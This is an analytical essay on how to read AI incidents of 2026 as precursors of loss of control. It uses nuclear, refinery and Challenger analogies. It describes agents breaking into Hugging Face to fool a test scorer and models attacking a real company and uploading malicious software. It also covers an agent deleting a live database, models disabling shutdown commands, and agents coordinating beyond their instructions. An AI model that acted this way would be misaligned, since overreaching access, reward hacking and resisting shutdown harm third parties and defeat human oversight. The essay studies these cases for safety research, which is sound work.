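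Nuclear regulators do this kind of calculation for real plants. Analysts in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* read the event reports that plants must file and use computer models of each plant to estimate how close an event came to damaging the reactor core. If an event such as a loss of grid power set off a dangerous sequence, they estimate the probability that core damage would follow, given what had already happened. If a safety system was out of order, they estimate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. A fault counts as a precursor if it raised that probability by at least one in a million. An "important" precursor involves a probability of at least one in 10,000, and a "significant" one at least one in 1,000.

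According to Hunter (2025), *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, nuclear plants filed 165 reports in 2024. Analysts screened out 141 and examined the other 24, nine of which were accident precursors. They added a tenth from an inspection of a fault that no plant had reported this way. One of the ten was a loss of grid power at the South Texas plant in July. The reactor shut down automatically, the emergency generators and pumps started, and the analysts put the chance of core damage at four in a million. Another was only a fault in the ventilation for an emergency generator at the Catawba plant, which counted because it lasted 274 days.

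The programme also shows that a simple count of incidents can mislead. Hunter lists 74 precursors in the decade to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both of which began with a loss of grid power, account for about 65% of the total risk. Hunter finds no statistically significant increase in precursors of any kind and takes this as a sign that plant operators and the NRC are managing the risk effectively. The same report counts 16 precursors involving emergency diesel generators in three years, which equals the highest number in the programme's history. That isn't a significant trend either, but those generators are a main defence when the grid fails.

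Nobody can yet score an AI incident in this way. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that there is no established way to break a route to loss of control into steps that analysts can quantify. No catastrophic case has occurred from which to estimate a base rate, and tests of what models tend to do are still too immature to supply reliable probabilities. A precise figure for the risk would therefore mostly reflect the assumptions behind it. Precursor analysis can still help people ask questions about an AI incident, such as which barriers were left and what could defeat several of them at once.

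### Pyramids, power laws and Texas City

A much older approach needs no model of how accidents happen. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every accident that caused a major injury there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. Safety managers drew these figures as a pyramid, and many concluded that reducing the small accidents at the bottom would reduce the serious ones at the top in proportion.

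Critics have attacked both the data and the conclusion. The safety engineer Fred Manuele tried to trace Heinrich's original records and found that none were available to check. Heinrich's ratio was also about accidents of the same kind. A fall from a ladder may do no damage or break someone's neck, depending on luck, so an employer can learn something about fatal falls from harmless ones, but not from any number of paper cuts.

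The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 shows what can happen when managers track the wrong kind of small failure. Workers restarting a processing unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and ignited. Fifteen people died and about 180 were injured. BP had been tracking personal injuries from causes such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents. An independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that the company had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence that it was preventing fires and explosions.

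Small events of the right kind had occurred at Texas City. The US Chemical Safety Board reported in 2007 that there had been eight earlier serious releases of flammable material from the same vent stack, and that the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most previous start-ups. Neither BP nor Amoco, the refinery's earlier owner, had investigated. AI incidents also need to be sorted by kind. Thousands of wrong answers from chatbots provide very little evidence about loss of control, but a handful of cases in which agents obtained access that nobody gave them could provide much more.

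Some analysts go further than a fixed ratio and fit a power law, a curve on which frequency falls by a constant factor each time severity rises by a constant factor. If the exponent is *a*, events at least *S* times as severe happen 1/*S*ᵃ times as often. For example, events at least 1,000 times as severe are one thousandth as frequent if the exponent is 1, and one millionth as frequent if it is 2.

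If 100 AI incidents a year each cost at least £10,000, an exponent of 1 would imply a loss of at least £10 million about once in ten years, while an exponent of 2 would imply one about once in 10,000 years. Analysts cannot estimate the exponent very precisely from a short record that contains mostly small incidents and omits many others. Any error in the estimate grows as they extend the curve to larger losses.

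Earthquakes follow such a curve quite well. In a typical region, earthquakes of magnitude 5 or above are about ten times as common as those of magnitude 6 or above. The extrapolation works because small and large earthquakes share a mechanism, rock slipping along a fault. It fails at the highest magnitudes because a fault's length limits how large an earthquake it can produce.

Extrapolating from small events to large ones is much less reliable if the large ones have a mechanism of their own. A shop's records of petty theft would not help it predict a fraud by its own directors. The physicist Didier Sornette calls extreme events of this sort, which lie outside the pattern of the smaller ones, "dragon-kings". *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies a similar idea to AI. The book argues for halting the development of superintelligence,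 meaning AI far more capable than people. The web page argues that a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. Harm might stay trivial until a system could overcome every defence, and then become total.

If that is correct, the small losses so far are not reassuring, but a rise in small losses would not establish that a catastrophe was coming either. The argument is an analogy rather than a measurement, though, and small and large events may be less separate than it suggests. Agents in the Hugging Face attack reached the internet, gained administrator control and coordinated with one another, all of which appear in scenarios of far more serious losses. It seems more useful to ask which parts of a large failure have already occurred than to extrapolate from the size of past losses.

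### How near misses mislead people

Even a true precursor is useful only if people interpret it correctly, and there is good experimental evidence that they often don't. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission ended in success, failure or a near miss. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and clearly lower after a failure.

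In further studies, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggests that those who knew felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. This weakens one possible defence of their choices, which is that they reasoned like the regulator above and lowered their estimate of the danger because the system had survived.

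The details of a near miss affect how people respond to it. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) describes a hurricane experiment in which some participants were told about an earlier near miss with no bad consequences. They were less likely to protect themselves than people who had heard nothing about earlier storms or had heard about a near miss with obvious damage. Their general willingness to take risks had not changed, but they had become more optimistic. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) attributes riskier choices to seeing a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. People who see it as a disaster that almost happened tend to take more precautions. Researchers writing for PreventionWeb, a disaster-risk site, call these readings "resilient" and "vulnerable", and note that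 almost any near miss can support either.

Most of the AI incidents of 2026 had few visible consequences for the general public, so these experiments suggest that people will discount them. But none of the participants ran an AI company, and a developer facing questions from lawyers, journalists and a government may react differently from a volunteer reading about a hurricane.

Organisations can also get used to danger gradually. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 despite years of evidence that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in its booster rockets. The seals failed and all seven people on board died. The designers had not expected this damage, but when it appeared on earlier flights, engineers analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. Each safe return made the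 next instance look more normal. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She did not think the engineers were reckless or had knowingly broken the rules.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who was on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, singled out one inference as especially bad. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded a seal to a third of its radius. Tests had shown that a seal would not fail until the damage was about three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the design did not allow for any erosion, so the erosion showed that the engineers did not understand what was happening, and they could not treat the remaining two thirds as a margin of safety.

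This process can occur without exotic technology. Banja (2010), in *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery*, describes how serious breaches of standard practice in medicine can persist for years until staff regard them as normal. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised letting the test run continue, which might have been an ordinary misjudgement made with incomplete information. A habit of letting such runs continue because previous ones had ended harmlessly would be much closer to the process Vaughan described.

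### Accidents without a broken part

Calculations with barriers treat an accident as a series of failures, each of which someone could in principle identify. Many safety researchers think this leaves out an important class of accidents. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) builds on a theory by the engineer Nancy Leveson that treats safety as a problem of control. Controllers, who may be people, software or institutions, give instructions to a process and receive feedback about its state. An accident becomes possible when this structure no longer keeps the process within safe limits. This can happen even when every part works as intended, because a correct instruction can arrive too late or a controller can act on outdated information.

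OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face attack fits this picture fairly well. An investigator looking only for a broken component would miss much of what went wrong. The alerts worked and staff responded to them, but testing resumed before the responsible leaders understood the problem.

Carlucci and colleagues used three methods from this tradition to study a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally, reconstructing its controls from public documents. The documents describe technical controls such as monitoring and access limits in some detail, but are much vaguer about who has the authority to act on a warning. One named controller could expand a model's use before an audit, but the documents named nobody who could restrict it. The researchers also compared a 30-minute monitoring delay with the speed at which agents act, and concluded that an otherwise valid intervention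 could come too late to work. They add that small, routine changes in how people work can gradually make safeguards less independent of one another, which would cause the shared failures in the table above.

A contained incident can therefore reveal a great deal about an organisation, even if the agent's behaviour has a mundane explanation. Late detection, unclear authority or a warning that never reaches senior managers would matter just as much with a more dangerous agent.

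This approach also has limits. Carlucci and colleagues describe a composite company, and some of the responsibilities that appear to be missing may exist but not be public. Barrett and colleagues do not try to address alignment, and they leave open whether their framework would apply to systems far more capable than today's. An investigator can also find some delay or misunderstanding in the control structure after any accident, but might find just as many in an organisation that never has a serious one. Such findings help identify dangerous organisations only if they are more common in them than in safe ones.

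### When should containment reassure?

Every contained incident is evidence that the hazard exists and that some barrier held. People who are worried about AI tend to emphasise the hazard, while those who aren't tend to emphasise the barrier. Readers of *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan's history of accidents and false alarms involving American nuclear weapons, have a similar disagreement. They can attribute the absence of an accidental nuclear explosion to luck or to robust safeguards.

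Suppose a developer expects an AI to escape its test environment once a year and thinks the remaining barriers have a one in ten chance of failing each time. It therefore expects an accident about once in ten years. The next year there are ten escapes, and the barriers stop them all. The developer might reasonably halve its estimate of the barriers' failure rate, to one in 20. But if it now expects ten escapes a year, it should expect an accident about once in two years, five times as often as before, even though the barriers seem more reliable.

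Ten successes are not much of a test either. If a barrier has held ten times out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in four, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the barrier fails less than once in 1,000 times, a developer would need about 3,000 successes in a row, under conditions similar to those it will face later. No company could responsibly collect that many real escapes, so it would have to attack its own barriers in controlled tests and try to make those attacks as hard to resist as the ones it fears.

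How much a successful containment shows also depends on how hard the agent was to contain. Suppose an observer thinks a developer's controls are equally likely to be robust or fragile. If robust controls would contain a clumsy, short-lived agent 99% of the time and fragile ones 90% of the time, a successful containment raises her confidence that the controls are robust from 50% to only 52%. If the agent had been much harder to contain, so that fragile controls would have succeeded only 30% of the time and robust ones still 99%, the same success would raise her confidence to 77%.

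Containment should therefore be most reassuring when a purpose-built barrier stopped an agent that was seriously testing it, and other independent barriers remained behind it. By that standard, the record of 2026 is mixed. PyPI's quick removal of Mythos 5's malicious software is good evidence that this defence works against that sort of upload. AISI's fast shutdown is less reassuring because it depended on an alert from monitoring that nobody had built for the test. The budget that ended the January run would have stopped a harmless agent at the same point, so it gives no evidence about whether anyone could detect or resist a dangerous one. A server that happens to stop responding is even less reassuring.

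People can also gain confidence by finding the cause of an incident and removing it. *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts AI with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to redesign it after identifying the probable causes, which included damaged wiring, flammable materials and an atmosphere of pure oxygen. The book argues that AI developers instead retrain a model until bad behaviour becomes rare, without learning exactly what produced it.

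That contrast is too sharp for the incidents of 2026, because any engineer could recognise and repair some of their causes. For instance, once Anthropic knew about the open internet connection, it knew what to fix. It is much harder to explain why Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after acknowledging that it was attacking a real company's system.

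## Were the incidents caused by the models' aims or by their instructions and surroundings?

The simplest explanation for Claude Opus 4.7's persistence is that it was following instructions. Anthropic had told it to break into a company's system, set no limits on where it could look, and wrongly assured it that it had no internet access. If that fully explains the incident, it is evidence of bad test design and only weak evidence of how more capable AI would behave in better conditions. Alternatively, the model may have been disposed to carry on even when it had good reason to stop. In that case, closing the internet connection removed one opportunity for the behaviour but not its cause.

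### The case for an ordinary explanation

In July, Anthropic argued that its own incidents arose from the models' instructions and surroundings. In a hacking exercise, the model is told to attack another machine. Practice networks often include realistic details, so a realistic target did not prove that the model had left the exercise. Anthropic thought the models would probably never have gone online if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. It saw no sign in any run that a model was "pursuing a goal of its own".

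In Homeland Security Newswire's *The 'War Games' Problem*, a scholar of technology law argues that if developers don't specify what software is allowed to do, it will try every option that leads to its goal. Computer scientists, the scholar says, have known this for decades. The title refers to the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a teenager starts what he thinks is a computer game about nuclear war, and a military computer keeps playing to win after he has switched off his own machine. The scholar uses the name for any AI that pursues a fixed objective, and objects that headlines about agents "going rogue" treat software as a person and imply that the companies could have done little to prevent the trouble.

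That implication is convenient for the companies. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, objected to it in September, saying he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He added that when AI companies had claimed a system had escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

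In Brinsa's own example, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a login problem in late April while doing ordinary work at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent took a credential from an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. The backups were stored close enough to be destroyed too. This took about nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the credential permitted deletion and the cloud provider didn't ask for confirmation. Brinsa is right to emphasise access, because a confirmation step might have saved the database whatever the agent's reasons. But the case does not fit the theory of unstated limits well, because the agent broke limits that PocketOS had stated.

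Researchers at AISI had published a more careful version of the sceptical case a year before the incidents. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. One chimpanzee, Washoe, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. He also asked whether the chimpanzees had simply learned that a frantic stream of signs for food or tickles would bring the reward sooner. Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs long, all of them pleas for an orange.

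Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in studies of scheming, such as a reliance on anecdotes, too few control conditions and no clear statement of what a more mundane explanation would predict. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs", let it discover that its developers wanted something else, and found that it would sometimes disable an oversight mechanism. Some researchers also treat a chain of thought as a record of the model's actual thinking, which others dispute. Summerfield and colleagues accept that training can produce misaligned goals, and they want more rigorous methods because they take the risk seriously.

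Parts of the ordinary explanation fail without an experiment. Switching off the safeguards explains why nothing blocked the agents' actions, but not why they attempted them. In its July cases, Anthropic had removed the filters and monitoring used in its released products, but the models still had their safety training. METR reports that neither OpenAI model was a "helpful-only" version either. A misconfigured connection cannot explain AISI's case, because the internet access there was deliberate.

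Ferguson's description of the audit trails doesn't match what METR found in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI instructed the agents to use one specified weakness in their target and said that other approaches would fail. The agents discussed this rule extensively. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Ferguson could still be right that OpenAI is responsible, since it trained the models and set up their surroundings.

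### Replaying the moment of decision

A transcript of one run cannot show what the model would have done if it had seen different evidence. For its September assessment, Anthropic tried to find this out by resampling, in which researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, change something the model had seen, and run the model again from there many times. Another AI model then grades how often the action in question follows.

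Suppose the bookkeeper's agent had written that the bank account was only a demonstration. An investigator could restart the agent from its record just before the first payment, 100 times with that record unchanged and 100 times with an added notice that the account held real money. If the agent paid because it believed the account was a demonstration, it should pay less often after seeing the notice. If it pays just as often, its stated belief was probably not the reason.

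Anthropic ran this kind of test on all three of the incidents it had disclosed in July.

| Model and moment | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, about to commit to uploading malicious software | None | Went ahead in about 45% of replays |
| | Signs of a real network | Still about 45% |
| | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded by the original route |
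| Claude Opus 4.7, having found the real company | None | Acted against the company's site in 69% |
| | A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| | A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| | An operator's note forbidding access | 0% |
| Internal research model, on recognising a real company | None | Stopped in 5.5% |
| | A fictional company name | Stopped in 0% |
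| | A statement, added to its reasoning, that the situation was real | Stopped in 100% |

The results for Mythos 5 count most strongly against the ordinary explanation. In about 11% of unaltered replays, the model wrote, just before committing to the upload, that the target might be real. Adding signs of a real network raised this to 88%, yet the model went ahead about as often as before. It stopped using its original route only when a line in the transcript left no doubt that the target was real. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the software in 22% of replays.

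Mythos 5 could also interpret the evidence correctly. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to be a sign of a real system. During the run, the model clearly labelled only about 1% that way. The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it decided on the upload, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the software, more than 1,000 actions later, that share was close to zero.

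Anthropic identifies two faults in its models' behaviour, biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that help justify the model's own actions. Recklessness is a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. Anthropic had reported milder forms of both before the incidents.

Opus 4.7 was reckless in a different way from Mythos 5. When researchers asked whether its target was a real operating company, it said yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation, most often explaining that the company had some arrangement with the exercise's organisers. Evidence that the company was real therefore didn't change its behaviour, but evidence that access was forbidden changed it a lot. An explicit rule would probably have prevented this incident. However, without prompting, Opus 4.7's reasoning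 raised the question of permission in only 1.5% of replays of key moments. When researchers asked who had authorised an attack on a real company's live system, it conceded every time that nobody had.

The internal research model did at least test whether the internet it had reached was real. It used about 50,000 tokens doing so, but wrongly concluded that the network was a replica. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays of that stretch. Separate copies judged 66% of the evidence to be signs of a real network, compared with 31% in the original run. This suggests biased reasoning, though less severe than in Mythos 5.

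One experiment with this model strongly supports the ordinary explanation. Researchers changed its instructions so that it could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason to think the environment had failed. In every replay, it then gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Like the early version of Opus 4.6 in January, it might have caused no harm if Anthropic had given it a working way to end the task.

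Clear instructions helped Mythos 5 too, but the effect wore off quickly. Researchers replayed the incident with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents and calls it a "momentum effect". Agents on long jobs often act hundreds of steps after reading their instructions, so a rule would be a weak protection if its effect faded this fast. A rule given at the start might hold better, since the model in these replays was already well into a harmful course of action when it read the reminder.

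### Limits of the experiments

The replays could not reproduce the live internet, so in longer ones a Claude model made up the responses that the agent received. The replays also began partway through a run in which the model had already misbehaved, which may have made further misbehaviour more likely. Anthropic designed the tests, ran them on its own models and relied on AI graders. It has more confidence in comparisons between conditions, which matter most for this question, than in any single percentage.

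It is much less clear whether Mythos 5 was being insincere. Anthropic used an experimental tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated, the translation included a signal that the environment was real. These translations can contain made-up content, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Behavioural tests were also ambiguous. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when researchers described their question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. This suggests that the audience affected its answers but does not establish what it believed.

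Anthropic found no concealment, coordination or goal beyond the assigned exercise in any of its four incidents. It concluded that these were severe cases of known faults and not a new kind of misalignment.

### Habits from training

Anthropic looked in training for the source of the disposition to press on regardless and found no single cause. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour on the ground that its surroundings were simulated, which was true. Many of these episodes involved practice websites where a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable, so the model tried guessing passwords or making up data instead. Anthropic suspects that so much training in simulations may lead models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. But the behaviour in these episodes became less common as Mythos 5's training went on, so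 training does not seem to have consistently rewarded it.

Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release probably contributed. It had trained two versions, one of them partly on impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Staff found the version trained without these tasks much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. It now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and finished training it with more tasks of this type. Its median score for biased reasoning was 2 on a ten-point scale where 1 is best, compared with 4 for the released model.

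The model learned a habit in training, and a flawed test let it act on that habit, so the behaviour was neither an aim it developed in secret nor simply a response to a bad prompt. Anthropic can change both the habit and the test, but if a company fixes only the test, its model will still have the habit in the next setting.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

METR couldn't use resampling to investigate the Hugging Face attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on OpenAI's research model, and OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. The investigators had to rely mainly on the agents' messages, actions and chains of thought.

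They concluded that the agents were trying to get a passing score. By one estimate in METR's report, 30 to 40% of the targets in ExploitGym are impossible to break into by the intended method. Agents stuck on impossible exercises soon worked out how to produce the right answers without completing them. But they had read a paper describing the test and believed that an automated scorer would also check their method, so they looked for ways to fool it. Some hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

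An AI classifier looked for reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and often found several in the same agent.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the exercises, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
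| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The classifier labelled understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or earlier records as the main motive for roughly 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail. The classifier was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Motives inferred from chains of thought deserve the same caution that Anthropic learned to apply to its July claims. In this case, though, the agents' messages and actions fit the labels, since most of their earlier work was also about getting past the scorer.

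These findings partly support the ordinary explanation, because faulty exercises gave the agents a reason to cheat and a shared service gave them a way to find one another. But the agents pursued the score while knowingly breaking OpenAI's rule about how to do the exercise, so they weren't simply pursuing their assigned task. This was reward hacking that spread from a test into another company's systems. Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of the attack. None of its released models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to reward hack carried it out in 38% of runs. That is fairly good evidence that training a model to reward hack can lead to this sort of attack, though it doesn't establish how OpenAI's model came to behave as it did.

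Some agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own run but might provide information useful to the others. One reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Training may have taught the agents to cooperate, which could explain this behaviour without loyalty or a shared cause. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to work with others in certain cases, but this question was outside the investigation's scope.

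The surroundings did not fully determine what the agents did, either. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong page where readers discuss METR's report, quotes an agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. That agent was an exception, since more than 90% of the agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in.

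### Resisting shutdown

Researchers had a similar dispute in 2025 over a much simpler experiment. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them that they might be shut down partway through. Some models disabled the shutdown command and carried on. Summerfield and colleagues note that the models sometimes did this even when explicitly told not to.

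Some commentators saw this as a sign of self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in July 2025 that the models had received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown. When they repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and made clear that shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. The same change eliminated it in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In their view, the models had been trying to finish their work.

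In a fuller paper published in September 2025, Palisade found that resistance varied with how clearly and strongly the instructions told the model to allow shutdown, which fits Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation. But some models still interfered when the instructions explicitly told them not to, up to 97% of the time. Surprisingly, they were also less likely to obey when the order was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. Unclear instructions therefore explain much of the behaviour, but probably not all of it.

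The 2026 incidents provide little evidence that the models were trying to preserve themselves. The early version of Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to end its own run, and the internal research model abandoned its task when researchers gave it a way to do so. Some of OpenAI's agents risked their own runs for the sake of others. A model that ends its own run could still resist deletion or retraining. But in these cases, the task or the score seems to have driven the agents' behaviour more than any aim of continuing to exist.

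### Does a takeover need a goal of its own?

People can accept all these findings and still disagree about whether the incidents are early warnings. One view is that a model would try to take control from people only if it had ambitions of its own, and investigators have found no such ambitions. On this view, an agent working to solve an exercise has no use for power once the exercise is over. It may do damage along the way, as a badly designed machine can, but better instructions and tighter access should deal with that.

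The behaviour of the agent that assigned the most work in OpenAI's tests offers some support for this view. It sent other agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the exercises, hoping there might be one. They found none, and METR reports that it then seemed to lose interest in the attack. The agent apparently valued access to a major company's servers only while that access might help with the score.

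Other people think that an agent's relentless pursuit of an assigned task is itself dangerous. They appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that an agent may seek power and resources whatever its final goal, because these are useful for almost any objective. The "War Games problem" fits this argument better than its author's reassuring conclusion suggests. The military computer in the film nearly starts a nuclear war because it has no ambition beyond winning a game. Similarly, an agent that tries every available route until it gets a score can do real harm without any deeper motive, even if it resembles an ape that has not learned language and signs at random until it gets an orange.

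Hundreds of OpenAI's agents sought credentials and infrastructure for something as trivial as a test result. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack "a major warning shot". Anthropic uses the same term for its own incidents and others from the summer, although it found no independent goals in its models. Both judgements make sense only if a model can be dangerous without a goal of its own.

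This second view seems closer to the evidence, but instrumental convergence is a claim about what would be useful to an agent, and it doesn't prove that a particular agent will go that far. Mythos 5 and the research model usually backed off when researchers made it clear that the target was real, and Opus 4.7 did so when an operator forbade access. An agent that reliably obeys clear orders is not resisting control, even if it is troublesome to supervise.

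More informative tests would have a person clearly order an agent to stop when it is well into a long job and has good reason to think the situation is real. If agents obeyed even when they could easily get round the order, the task-driven behaviour of 2026 would look like a fault that supervision can contain. If they got round the order to finish the job, people who fear that agents will pursue tasks relentlessly would have much stronger evidence, whether or not the agents had any further goal.

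What an agent does after its task is over would help show whether it has a goal of its own. If it has finished or lost the task but keeps its access, hides that access from people or tries to extend it, the task no longer explains its behaviour. The evidence would be stronger if the same model pursued the same end during unrelated jobs, especially if doing so lowered its score. Investigators would also have to rule out a habit learned in training. A learned habit would be the better explanation if removing flawed exercises from training also stopped the behaviour in settings that looked nothing like those exercises. As The Decoder reports, METR wants root-cause investigations to establish whether misbehaviour emerged suddenly or unexpectedly.

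The Hugging Face attack almost provided one of these tests. When the company cut off access on 13 July, some of the remaining agents noticed that their credentials no longer worked. One considered ways to get a new credential but decided to wait. Another guessed that the service was overloaded and also decided to wait. Neither seems to have realised that people had deliberately shut it out, so nobody knows what they would have done if they had known.

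## Are incidents becoming more frequent or more severe?

If the bookkeeper's agent makes one unauthorised payment in March and three in April, it may be getting worse, or she may have given it three times as many jobs or started checking her bank statement every day instead of once a week. If one of April's payments was for £9,000, her losses have grown even if the agent oversteps no more often than before.

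Claims about a trend in AI incidents can confuse three quantities. Frequency is how often agents act without authorisation for a given amount of work. Severity is how much harm an incident does. Exposure is how much work agents do and how much access they have.

The number of incidents that people report from real use has risen steeply. But in Anthropic's tests, its newest models misbehave much less often than Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the company's most worrying incident of the summer.

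### Incidents that users posted on X

The most systematic count comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected almost 3.4 million posts made on X, formerly Twitter, between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, used a word that suggested scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat.

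A cheap AI model discarded the posts that were clearly irrelevant and kept 183,420. The researchers call these posts "transcripts", but most were not good evidence of anything, because the model had been told to keep anything doubtful. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each post on a nine-point scale. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot of behaviour that looked more like misalignment or concealment than an ordinary error. About one in 200 posts, 895 in total, scored 5 or more. Merging reports of the same event left 698 incidents.

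These incidents are labelled "scheming-related", a much broader category than scheming because it includes misalignment without any concealment. In one case an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails and ignored repeated orders to stop. In the highest-scoring incident, which received 8 points, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

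About three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, so a slightly stricter reading of the scale would have removed most of them. The researchers checked the scoring on a sample of 52 posts, and Opus 4.6 agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts had agreed with each other. That is reassuring, but 52 posts is a small sample for a count that depends so heavily on borderline cases.

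Monthly incidents rose from 65 at the start of the period to 319 at the end, a 4.9-fold increase. Meanwhile, posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. If people had only been talking more about AI misbehaviour, one would expect incidents to have grown about as fast as the posts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues therefore think that real misbehaviour may have increased, either because the models' propensities changed or because more people were using agents. They add that users may instead have become more attentive and posted better evidence.

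### The missing denominator

Common Dreams, an American news site, reported the result as AI models scheming against users "nearly five times as often as they did in October". The study doesn't show that. To say how often something happens, one needs a denominator, in this case the number of jobs that agents did, and posts on X cannot supply it. The count depends on three things:

reported incidents = jobs × incidents per job × share of incidents that users report

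Suppose that in the first month agents did a million jobs, one job in 1,000 went wrong, and users posted good evidence of 6.5% of the failures. That gives 65 reported incidents. Suppose that in the last month agents did three million jobs and users posted good evidence of 11% of the failures, about 1.7 times the earlier share. If one job in 1,000 still went wrong, there would be 3,000 failures and 330 reports. The real count was 319, so in this invented case the agents would have behaved very slightly better even though the count rose almost fivefold.

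Other assumptions give quite different answers.

| Growth in jobs | Growth in share reported | What a 4.9-fold rise in reports would mean for incidents per job |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.9 times as many |
| None | 1.7-fold | 2.9 times as many |
| 3-fold | 1.7-fold | Almost no change |
| 6-fold | 1.7-fold | About half as many |

The 1.7 in the table is also an assumption. The study measured growth in the number of posts, not in the share of incidents that people report. Part of that growth may reflect worse behaviour, since more incidents would produce more posts. But users may have learned that a screenshot gets more attention than a complaint, in which case the share of incidents with good evidence could have grown much faster than the number of posts.

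Even the rate of incidents per job is hard to interpret, because an agent that works for a day has far more chances to overstep than one that works for a minute. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. As users hand over longer jobs, the rate per job can rise even if the rate per action stays the same.

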